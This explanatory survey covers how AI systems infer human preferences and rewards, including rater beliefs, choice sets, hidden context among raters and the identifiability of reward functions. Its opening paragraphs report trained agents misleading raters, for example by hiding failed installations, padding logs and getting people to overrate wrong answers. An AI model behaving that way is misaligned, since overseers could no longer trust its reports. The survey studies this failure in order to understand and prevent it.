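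A rater's suspicion can also cause problems, as in another example where the default log is empty when a package installs successfully. If the rater doubts that an empty log means success, the agent learns to produce a long log that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan next week's. If the rater is very trusting, the agent learns to skip the installation and let her assume it worked. Lang and colleagues prove that if a worse policy scores strictly higher than the best one under standard training, and the log depends only on what happened, then the worse policy must either make the rater overestimate it more or sacrifice some real performance to stop her underestimating it.

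These are toy examples with an idealised rater, but the effect also occurs with real people. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained with RLHF learned to get time-pressed people to overrate wrong answers and faulty programs.

Training that accounts for the rater's beliefs can often do better than standard training. Lang and colleagues compared the two on four versions of their examples, using a simulated rater. Standard training chose the wrong policy in all four, while training that accounted for her beliefs found the best policy in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the rater's choices did not contain enough information to identify the best policy. In the fourth version, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had been set to hide errors, so her choices could not show how she would value the two cases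 separately.

### Modelling the rater's beliefs

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people judge what happens on a computer by a limited number of features, since nobody forms a probability for every possible course of events. They suggest that a program should model how strongly the rater believes each feature is present. In one example, a program has the task of writing stories for a child called Alice, who rates four of them.

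| Story | Rule-breaking | Jumbled timeline | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Each of Alice's ratings is the sum of the features she perceives, weighted by how much she likes them. Stories 2 and 4 together show that a jumbled timeline is worth 2 to her and a moral lesson −1. Scariness must then be worth 1 and rule-breaking −2. Four ratings are enough if the program is given the features that matter and how Alice perceives each story. She also has to give exact ratings, which is hard for a child.

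Suppose a rater reviews four pieces of computer code, misses a security flaw in one, and rates it as highly as if it were safe. A program that assumes she saw the flaw will conclude that she doesn't mind flaws. If the program instead knows she missed it, it will conclude that her ratings give no evidence of how she feels about flaws, and that she might hate them or even like them. Her rating of one more piece of code, with a flaw she does notice, settles the question even though she is still wrong about the earlier one.

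In practice, someone has to find out what raters believe. Lang and Forré propose using a capable AI model's internal representations in place of the true features, and a second version of the model in place of the rater's beliefs. The second version could be the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or the model at an earlier, less capable stage of its training. A program would learn the rater's values using the second version and apply them using the first. Lang and Forré have not tested this, and they admit that a model told to imitate a person may change what it writes without changing how it represents the facts internally. The method also works only if the rater notices every kind of problem at least some of the time.

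### Everything as a choice

People also reveal what they want by correcting a robot, praising it or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices from a set of options. To interpret a piece of feedback, a program needs to know what else the person could have done, and what each option would mean for the robot's behaviour. They call the second part the grounding function, ψ. The probability of feedback c is then

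P(c) = exp(β × R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × R(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′.

| Feedback | The person's options | What an option means for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Everything she could have demonstrated | That behaviour |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned movement, bent to pass through the new position |
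| Off switch | Press it or leave it | Stay put from now on, or carry on as planned |
| Instruction | Everything she might have said | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Praise or punishment | One or the other | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |

The other options a person had can greatly affect what we infer from the one she chose. A robot told "do not go into the water" could obey by standing still forever. But if its owner had wanted that, she would probably have told it to stand still, so the robot can infer that she wants it to go somewhere by a dry route.

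Because every kind of feedback uses the same formula, a program can combine pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, as long as the pieces are independent of each other once the reward is known. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful once the program had a rough idea of the reward. A person's choice of feedback is also informative. For example, someone who reaches for the off switch has decided that a gentle push would not be enough.

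### The options somebody had in mind

In a comparison, the options are known because the program showed them to the rater. With most other feedback, the program has to guess which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger bag on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

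Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the flashy bag is worth 2 more to her than the plain one or 2 less. If she could choose either bag, she would buy the flashy one with probability 0.881 in the first case and 0.119 in the second, so seeing her buy it makes the robot 88% confident that she prefers it. If she saw only the flashy bag, she would have bought it in either case, so the robot should stay at 50%.

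Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds, where a robot watched a person walk to a goal past patches of lava. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong options. Some errors did no harm on average. Average regret was highest, at 2.06, when the person had options the robot hadn't considered and the robot also believed she had turned down an ideal route that was never open to her. It was 0.23 when the robot's list included all her real options as well as the ideal route. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a few cases of very high regret account for the high average. In one of these, the person could choose only between two long routes through lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot's list contained only that route and some shorter, safer ones, so it inferred that she preferred long routes and lava.

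Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming people have more options than they do. That is reasonable advice for avoiding disasters, but the robot in the peanut example assumed too many options and still misread the shopper.

Comparisons between two answers mostly avoid this problem, but a thumbs-up button doesn't, because the user is presumably comparing the answer with what she expected. As people come to expect more of language models, the same answer could go from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down even if what they want hasn't changed.

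### Raters who want different things

Developers usually pool the choices of many raters and fit a single reward model to them. If A beats B in 80% of comparisons, every rater may be unsure which is better, or 80% of raters may always prefer A and the other 20% always prefer B. The Bradley-Terry formula assigns the same reward gap of 1.39 in both cases.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. They prove that when every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

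Suppose 60% of raters like a short answer best, then a detailed one, then a rambling one. The other 40% like the detailed answer best, then the rambling one, then the short one.

| Answer | Beats short | Beats detailed | Beats rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores the detailed answer highest, although most raters prefer the short one to everything else. If the developers had left out the rambling answer, which is nobody's favourite, the short answer would have scored highest.

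Raters therefore have a reason to lie. If the 60% pretend to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's average falls to 40%, the rambling answer's rises to 50%, and the short answer wins with 60%.

Pooled comparisons also don't show how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose information about the grants is worth 10 to the poorest 20% of users and nothing to the rest, while essay tips are worth 1 to everybody. The grant information is worth 2 on average, twice as much as the tips, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. A method that counts only wins will neglect people with unusual needs, even if different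 people's utilities have no common scale.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that something hidden is dividing the raters. They tested the method on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict without any information about it. Many "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model break its rules, work by setting those two aims against each other. When the researchers lowered the reward model's scores for answers with a wide range, the model favoured jailbroken answers much less often. Developers still have to decide whose preferences should take priority.

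### Are preferences a good stand-in for values?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the basic thing to learn. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that a score records the resulting preference without the reasons behind it. Suppose a rater compares a blunt answer about a patient's poor prognosis with a kinder one that leaves it out. She picks the kinder answer because this patient didn't ask about the prognosis. The reward model learns to score the kinder answer higher, and an assistant trained on its scores may withhold the truth from a patient who did ask.

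They also doubt that a single number can represent values that people cannot weigh against each other. The rater might think that neither answer is better, and still think so after a slight improvement to the blunt one's wording. If the two answers had been exactly equal in value, that improvement should have made the blunt one better. A reward model cannot represent this, because for any two scores, either one is higher or they are equal.

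Preferences also change, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that they form partly through interaction with AI systems. It also argues that people have several layers of preferences. For example, someone may want to keep scrolling tonight and also want to be a person who reads books. A system that aims only to satisfy preferences has no basis for favouring one layer over the other, and it can succeed by changing what people want.

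Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their roles, such as the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these norms. They accept that modelling people as maximising their preferences has been very successful in economics and elsewhere, and that learning a reward suits narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Choosing a route to work is probably one such task.

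Another reason to keep preferences is that a reward function can transfer to new situations, as with the walk to work, and a program can use reward functions without assuming it has found the right one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes an approach in which each comparison rules out some reward functions, and the program chooses the action whose worst outcome under the remaining ones is least bad. This helps when the program has too little data, but not when no reward function could represent the person's values.

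Much of the critique concerns how developers interpret raters' choices, and developers can accept it and still use comparisons. They can ask raters which answer is more honest, or which better follows an agreed set of rules, and fit the same formula to the replies. Applying norms for a good assistant would require similar judgments, because people who agree on a rule about honesty can still disagree about whether the kinder answer breaks it.

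## Why can agents with different goals or beliefs behave alike?

Suppose the neighbour watched the woman walk to work until he knew exactly how often she takes each turning. Suppose also that she plans well and that he knows how she plans. He still could not work out her reward function, because many different reward functions lead to exactly the same choices. He would face further problems if she planned badly or if he misjudged how she plans.

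Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward function partially identifiable when behaviour rules out some candidates but leaves more than one. The remaining ambiguity hardly matters for copying the behaviour, as with Abbeel and Ng's car, but matters a great deal for predicting what the agent will do in new conditions. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model of their past behaviour may not predict their response to a new policy.

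### More unknowns than observations

The ambiguity is greatest when an agent always takes its best action, because its behaviour then shows which action is best but not by how much. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) describes the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the agent's policy optimal. This set is infinite, however many demonstrations the observer collects. It includes a function that gives everything a reward of 0, and one that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to anything else.

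A softmax agent's behaviour reveals more, because how often it chooses each action shows the gaps in value between the actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use a count to explain why this is still not enough to determine the rewards. If there are n states with k actions in each, the observer has n × k rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, one too few for each state. For a walk with five junctions and three turnings at each, that means 15 unknown rewards and only 10 independent probabilities.

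The missing number can be taken to be the value of the state, V(s), which depends on everything that may happen afterwards. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can choose these values however he likes, and exactly one reward function will then fit the policy:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The simplest choice is to set V to zero everywhere. With β at 1, this leaves

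R(s, a) = log π(a | s)

which we can call the log-policy reward. The woman who takes the park on 73% of mornings gets a reward of log 0.73 = −0.31 for the park and log 0.27 = −1.31 for the road. The softmax rule turns these numbers straight back into 73% and 27%. The same trick works for any softmax agent, whatever it really wants, and Rawat and Rust use it to show that a perfect fit to behaviour is no evidence that the estimated rewards are right.

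An agent with the log-policy reward has no reason to plan, since no state is better than any other. If the woman walks down a noisy street to reach a cash machine, her log-policy reward implies that she prefers the noisy street for its own sake. It also implies that she would make the same choice at each junction even if all the streets beyond it changed. In effect, the log-policy reward is imitation learning written as a reward function, and it predicts behaviour just as poorly when conditions change.

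### Moving a reward to a different moment

We can describe the ambiguity more exactly. Take any reward function, assign an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state, and define

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based reward shaping, where Φ is the potential. Andrew Ng and colleagues analysed it in 1999. Engineers use it to give a learning program hints along the way without changing which policy is best.

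Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the agent's reward when it moves from s to s′, then subtracts Φ(s′) one step later, when it moves on. The agent discounts the later amount by γ, so the two cancel. Only the −Φ(s) from the agent's current state remains, and it is the same whichever action the agent takes. Shaping therefore changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Kang gives a short proof along these lines. For a softmax agent whose discount factor and world model the observer knows, shaping is also the only source of ambiguity. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for the economists' model in 2002, and Cao and colleagues proved it for the machine learning version.

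For example, suppose two women, Rosa and Bella, can each turn left from home towards a bakery or right towards a post office. After that they go home, and nothing else affects their reward. Both have a discount factor of 0.9. Rosa enjoys the left-hand road, which has a reward of 1 for her, and everything else has a reward of 0. Bella dislikes the left-hand road, which has a reward of −0.8 for her, but she gets a reward of 2 when she leaves the bakery with her bread. She leaves the bakery one step later, so turning left is worth

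−0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1

to her. Turning right is worth 0 to both women. They therefore favour the left by the same margin, 1 to 0, and no record of their walks could tell them apart. Bella's reward function is Rosa's with a potential of −2 at the bakery and 0 everywhere else.

Now the bakery and the post office swap places. Rosa still favours the left-hand road by 1 to 0. Bella favours the right-hand road, because turning right is now worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to her, while turning left would give her −0.8. The table also includes the log-policy reward and gives the softmax probabilities for β = 1.

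| Reward function | Turning left | Turning right | Leaving the bakery | Chance of left before the swap | Chance of left after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa's | 1 | 0 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Bella's | −0.8 | 0 | 2 | 73.1% | 6.9% |
| Log-policy | −0.31 | −1.31 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Rosa wants to walk along the left-hand road for its own sake (a final desire), while Bella wants to walk along it only because it leads to bread (an instrumental desire). An observer who watches them in only one environment can't reliably tell the two kinds of desire apart, even though the difference affects what each woman does next. Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

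A more sophisticated learning algorithm does not solve the problem. Adversarial IRL, for instance, is designed to separate the reward from a potential, but Kang shows that if training succeeds perfectly, the two add up to log π(a | s), which the observer could have calculated from the choice probabilities. Dividing that total correctly requires further assumptions, such as that rewards depend on places and not on actions. Under that assumption, an observer would conclude that the bakery is worth 1/0.9 = 1.11 more than the post office. That is wrong for Rosa, who doesn't care about the bakery, and too low for Bella.

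Uncertainty about an action's outcome creates another ambiguity. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on the outcome as well as on the action itself. Suppose a baker gives out free cake on half of all days, and customers find out only when they arrive. A customer who gets a reward of 2 on cake days and 0 on other days will make the same choices as one who gets 1 every day, since the averages are equal. If the baker starts giving out cake every day, the averages will differ, and the two customers may then choose differently.

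### The same goal with different beliefs

After the swap, Bella turns right only if she knows about it. A woman who turns left the next morning may be like Rosa, or she may be like Bella but unaware of the swap.

An observer who must estimate beliefs as well as rewards has far more unknowns. With five junctions and three turnings at each, a world model contains 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 transition probabilities, 60 of them independent, but the observer still has only 10 independent choice probabilities to work from. Economists therefore often assume that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption.

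Bellot and colleagues show that even this assumption may not be enough to predict what an agent will do in a new environment. Their observer knows the agent's goal and knows that the agent maximises expected utility. The agent is also "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about what each action would lead to in its present environment are all correct. Its world model is a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others and on hidden factors, and so implies what would happen if somebody changed a variable. Bellot and colleagues use this model to describe the agent's behaviour and make no claim about how the agent works inside, much as Dennett would.

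In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. A patient's blood pressure is either 0 or 1. Each patient also has one of five equally common hidden types. At present, treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 60%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1.

Patients then start taking a second drug, which sets everybody's blood pressure to 1. The table shows two world models the AI could have.

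| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | What cures them without the drug | What cures them with it, Model 1 | What cures them with it, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

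The models make the same predictions for every patient without the drug, so they fit all the data equally well. With the drug, their predictions still match for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure it doesn't change, but differ for the other 60% of patients, because nobody has seen how those patients respond at a blood pressure of 1.

| | Expected utility of treatment 0 | Expected utility of treatment 1 | The AI's choice |
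|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, with the drug | 0.2 | 0.8 | Treatment 1 |
| Model 2, with the drug | 0.8 | 0.4 | Treatment 0 |

Under both models, the AI has the same goal, makes no mistakes, and has behaved the same way until now. So someone who had watched it treat a million patients could not predict what it would do next.

### How far can an observer predict?

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one of its actions, whichever possible world model the agent has. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. If the agent has only two treatments to choose from, the definitions are equivalent.

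Their first theorem gives an exact test for situations like the medical one, in which somebody fixes a variable at a known value. The observer starts with the cases that already have that value, because fixing it doesn't change them. To find out whether he can rule out treatment 0, he assumes that in all the other cases treatment 1 would fail and treatment 0 would succeed. If treatment 1 still does better overall, the AI will not choose treatment 0. If neither treatment 1 nor any other available treatment passes this test, then two world models exist that fit all the data but disagree about whether treatment 0 is worse. When the agent can see something about each case, such as the patient's age, the test takes that into account too.

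In the example, 40% of patients already have a blood pressure of 1. Treatment 1 cures all of them, so with the drug it will cure between 40% and 100% of patients. Treatment 0 cures half of them, so it will cure between 20% and 80%. The AI could therefore think treatment 1 is up to 80 percentage points better than treatment 0, or up to 40 points worse, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

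The test is easier to pass when the new situation resembles what the agent usually sees. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 1 would cure 80 of those 90 while treatment 0 would cure 30. With the drug, treatment 1 would then cure at least 80% of all patients and treatment 0 at most 40%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not prescribe treatment 0.

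If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure is going to change, the observer can't rule out any action, no matter how much data he has. Partial information about the change helps a little. Suppose the AI moves to a hospital where 90% of patients, rather than 40%, have a blood pressure of 1, and nobody knows why. For those patients, the AI could think treatment 1 is up to 100 points better than treatment 0, but no more than about 55 or 56 points worse. The true limits may be narrower, since the theorem for this case doesn't give the tightest possible ones.

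These results assume that the AI is right about its present environment and that the observer knows its goal. Bellot and colleagues relax both assumptions for the drug example. If the AI's beliefs about present patients may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, the range, which was −40 to +80 points, widens to about −55 to +88. If instead the AI has its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that it counts at least 90% of the patients who really recover as healthy, the range is −64 to +82. If the AI's idea of health may have nothing to do with recovery, any difference from −100 to +100 is possible.

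Some of an agent's beliefs may never show in its behaviour. On one definition, a treatment decision is fair to a patient if the patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as the other sex. Nobody can observe the same patient in both groups. Bellot and colleagues prove that whatever an AI does, it could believe either that its decisions are perfectly fair in this sense or that belonging to the other group would have changed the patient's expected utility by at least 0.5, on a scale where the largest possible change is 1.

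### Watching the agent in several environments

An observer who sees Rosa and Bella both before and after the swap can tell them apart. Let x be how much more a woman likes the left-hand road than the right-hand one, and let y be how much more she likes leaving the bakery than leaving the post office. The gaps in value between turning left and turning right are

before the swap: x + 0.9y

after the swap: x − 0.9y

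The observer can infer both of an agent's gaps from how often she turns left. Rosa's gaps are both 1, so x is 1 and y is 0. Bella's are 1 and −2.6, so x is −0.8 and y is 2.

Cao and colleagues prove that if a softmax agent acts on the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, an observer can recover that function up to a constant, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies two or three experts who share a reward function but act in different environments. Rawat and Rust report its finding that observing experts in environments with suitably independent transition probabilities can guarantee correct predictions in other environments, even if it doesn't determine the reward completely.

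A small difference between environments may be enough to tell two agents apart in theory but not in practice. Suppose the shops don't swap, but on one morning in ten a diversion sends each woman to the shop the other road normally leads to. Rosa would still turn left 73.1% of the time, and Bella 65.5%. A hundred mornings would not be enough to tell them apart reliably. After the full swap, with Rosa at 73.1% and Bella at 6.9%, a couple of weeks would probably be enough.

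Changing how much the agents care about the future can also help an observer tell them apart. At a discount factor of 0.3, turning left is worth −0.8 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.2 to Bella, so she favours the right, while Rosa still favours the left. Cao and colleagues prove that two different discount factors in the same environment can be enough to recover a reward function up to a constant. This seems hard to arrange with people, since the observer would need to know both discount factors and be sure that nothing else about the person's desires had changed.

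A deadline can have a similar effect, because an agent has no future to plan for on its last move. If Rosa and Bella had to turn back before reaching either shop, Rosa would choose the left-hand road and Bella the right. Cao and colleagues also work out when an observer can use a deadline to recover rewards that stay the same over time.

All these methods work only if the agent wants the same things throughout and understands each environment. If Bella hasn't heard about the swap, the observer will infer that she enjoys the left-hand road.

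Data from several environments also helps when the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs. Suppose the observer wants to know what the medical AI will do when one drug fixes patients' blood pressure and another fixes their weight. If the AI has already learned how its treatments affect patients taking only the blood-pressure drug, and the observer has those results, he can narrow down the world models the AI might have. Bellot and colleagues prove that this evidence tightens the limits on the AI's preferences.

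Knowing some of the AI's causal assumptions also helps. Suppose the observer knows that the AI thinks blood pressure is unrelated to any hidden difference between patients. The AI will then expect everyone on the drug to respond like the patients who already had a blood pressure of 1. Treatment 1 cures all of those patients and treatment 0 cures only half, so the AI will prescribe treatment 1. But the observer can't learn that assumption from the original behaviour, because it fits both models.

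### Choosing the experiments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who can design the agent's environments, as a psychologist studying a mouse can rebuild the maze between trials. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that its rewards depend only on the state. If the observer can set any transition probabilities, he needs only a small (logarithmic) number of experiments to learn everything about the reward function that behaviour could reveal.

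The psychologist could do this with the lotteries that von Neumann and Morgenstern used. Suppose he already knows which chambers of the maze the mouse likes most and least, and scores them 1 and 0. He offers the mouse a choice between a third chamber and a lottery with a 50% chance of the best chamber and a 50% chance of the worst. If the mouse takes the third chamber, that chamber's score is above 0.5, so he next raises the chance of the best chamber to 75%. Each choice halves the range of possible scores, so ten choices measure the score to within about a thousandth. He can build one such choice for every chamber into the same maze, so a larger maze doesn't need many more rounds.

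No experiment can determine the zero or the unit of these scores, as with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. An agent that is indifferent to everything poses a stranger problem. Every action is optimal for it, so it could happen to behave just like a mouse that loves cheese, and no experiment could rule this out. Amin and Singh sensibly ignore this possibility. It does not arise for softmax agents, because an indifferent one would choose all actions with equal probability.

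Most observers can't set the transition probabilities freely. For an observer with a fixed list of possible environments, Amin and Singh suggest choosing the one that should reveal most about the reward, then using the results to choose the next. They prove that this does nearly as well as the best possible plan. But an economist studying car taxes in Denmark can't change the environment between trials.

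### Knowing the reward for one action

Someone who can watch an agent in only one environment needs other information to work out its rewards. Already knowing the reward of one action in every state provides exactly enough.

Kang sets out the steps for an anchor action a₀ whose reward is 0, with β at 1. The softmax rule implies that

V(s) = γ Σ T(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′) − log π(a₀ | s)

If an agent rarely takes the anchor action, log π(a₀ | s) is a large negative number, so V(s) is high, because the agent must have something better to do. The values are the only unknowns in this equation, so the observer can solve for them and then work out all the other rewards.

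Using an anchor works well when there is good reason to believe it. For example, anyone could look up the price of the engine replacements available to the bus company's maintenance manager. A reader who gives up on a serial presumably gets nothing more from it.

A wrong anchor can produce wrong rewards that still fit the data. Suppose the neighbour assumes that turning right, leaving the bakery and leaving the post office all have a reward of 0. He will calculate that turning left has a reward of 1, which is correct for Rosa. If he is watching Bella, the same answer is wrong, but it will fit her behaviour perfectly until the morning after the shops swap. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang's description is fair while the environment stays the same, but people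 usually estimate rewards to predict behaviour in a new environment, where Rawat and Rust's warning matters more.

An observer who already knows all the rewards can work out beliefs instead, as in the study of tennis servers.

### Predictions that don't depend on the choice of reward

An observer may not need to know which reward function is correct if all those that fit the behaviour lead to the same prediction. Suppose the council offers a voucher worth 0.5 to anyone who turns right, and the shops stay where they are. Turning left is still worth 1 to both Rosa and Bella, and turning right is now worth 0.5, so each turns left 62.2% of the time. The same holds for every reward function that fits their walks, because these functions still differ only by shaping after the voucher is added to each. The neighbour can therefore predict the effect of the voucher without knowing which woman he is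 watching, but he would need to know this to predict the effect of moving the bakery.

Rawat and Rust describe research by economists that identifies other predictions of this kind. This research makes the ambiguity less worrying for anyone with a particular question, but it is little help in finding out what an agent cares about in general.

When the compatible reward functions give different answers, the observer can still work out how far apart those answers are. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, a simulated person called Alice assigns different rewards to balls, squares and triangles along a road. A program has to estimate how much she prefers a driver who always steers right to one who always steers left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the compatible reward functions give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The program chooses the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong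 by more than 0.82. Picking a compatible reward function arbitrarily could have given an error as large as 1.64. The range includes both negative and positive numbers, so the feedback isn't enough to determine which driver Alice prefers.

The range of reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour is much harder to work out when there are many states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no method can learn the whole range efficiently in large problems, even when rewards and transitions have a simple linear form. They propose testing particular reward functions instead, measuring each one's compatibility by how much worse the agent's policy scores under it than the best policy would. If a woman always turns left, a reward function that makes turning right 0.1 better is nearly compatible with her behaviour, whereas one that makes it 4 better is not. Their algorithm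 can test reward functions efficiently in some problems with very large numbers of states. If Rosa and Bella always turned left, both women's reward functions would be fully compatible with that behaviour, so an observer would still need other evidence to choose between them.

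## Can mistakes be told apart from unusual goals?

Nearly every evening, Martin stops at a doughnut shop on his walk home and eats a doughnut, although there is a vegetarian café further along the same street. He may like doughnuts better than anything the café serves. He may prefer the café but give in when a doughnut is close. Or he may prefer the café but think it is much further away than it is.

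Rosa and Bella were hard to tell apart even though both planned well. With Martin, the observer also has to work out how well he plans.

Researchers often model giving in to temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Suppose k is 1, a café meal is worth 10 to Martin, a doughnut is worth 6, and the café is two steps past the doughnut shop. Six steps before the shop, the doughnut is worth 6/7 = 0.86 and the meal 10/9 = 1.11, so he intends to go to the café. At the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal 10/3 = 3.33, so he stops for the doughnut. An ordinary discount factor can't produce this reversal, because each step would raise both values by the same proportion.

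Suppose instead that he doesn't discount, each step lowers his utility by 1, and he thinks the café is six steps past the shop. He expects 10 − 6 = 4 from walking on, so he takes the doughnut. The café is actually two steps past the shop, so he would have got 10 − 2 = 8.

An observer could test Martin by asking him in the morning which meal he would like somebody to bring him that evening, or by telling him how far away the café is.

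| Explanation | At the shop | Ordering in the morning | At the shop, knowing the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes doughnuts better | Doughnut | Doughnut | Doughnut |
| He gives in to temptation | Doughnut | Café meal | Doughnut |
| He misjudges the distance | Doughnut | Café meal | Café meal |

The tests separate these three explanations, but there are others. If Martin likes doughnuts better and orders café meals only to impress his colleagues, he will make the same choices as someone who gives in to temptation.

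### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how many other explanations there are. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. Martin's planner would include his hyperbolic discounting and his mistake about the distance. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, including what Martin would do in situations that have never come up. The observer has to find p and R.

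Their no-free-lunch theorem states that for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy, π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. So Martin may want above all to swim the Channel, but be so bad at pursuing this that he eats doughnuts instead. Observing behaviour in more environments was enough to separate Rosa from Bella, but it doesn't help here because π already includes what Martin does in every environment.

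An assistant can't do much to protect Martin from this uncertainty. Suppose it can bring him a doughnut or a café meal, and the value of each to him could be anything from −1 to 1. He could lose at most 2, if the assistant brought the option worth −1 when the other option was worth 1. If it chose by tossing a coin, he could still lose 1 on average. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever an assistant in this position does, there is a reward function under which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

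Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. In terms of probability, the observer needs to know how likely Martin's policy would be under each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over planners, and behaviour alone doesn't supply P(p), the probability of each planner before seeing what Martin does.

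Three of the pairs that fit are especially easy to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and outputs Martin's policy | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Martin does, 0 for anything else | He is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does |
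| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Martin does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always picks the worst option |

A more worrying pair comes from reversing a sensible one. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs then cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

If Martin values the café meal at 10 and the doughnut at 6 but gives in to temptation, his behaviour fits values of −10 and −6 equally well, provided we assume his planner is perverse as well as impatient. An assistant that accepted the first account would help him get past the doughnut shop, while one that accepted the second would take him there because the doughnut would be less unpleasant than the meal.

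### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever two theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits can generate Martin's policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes very little code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
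2. A short piece of code can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. These are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A sensible pair contains information that the policy does not, such as how much of Martin's doughnut-eating is temptation and how much is taste. It is therefore probably longer.

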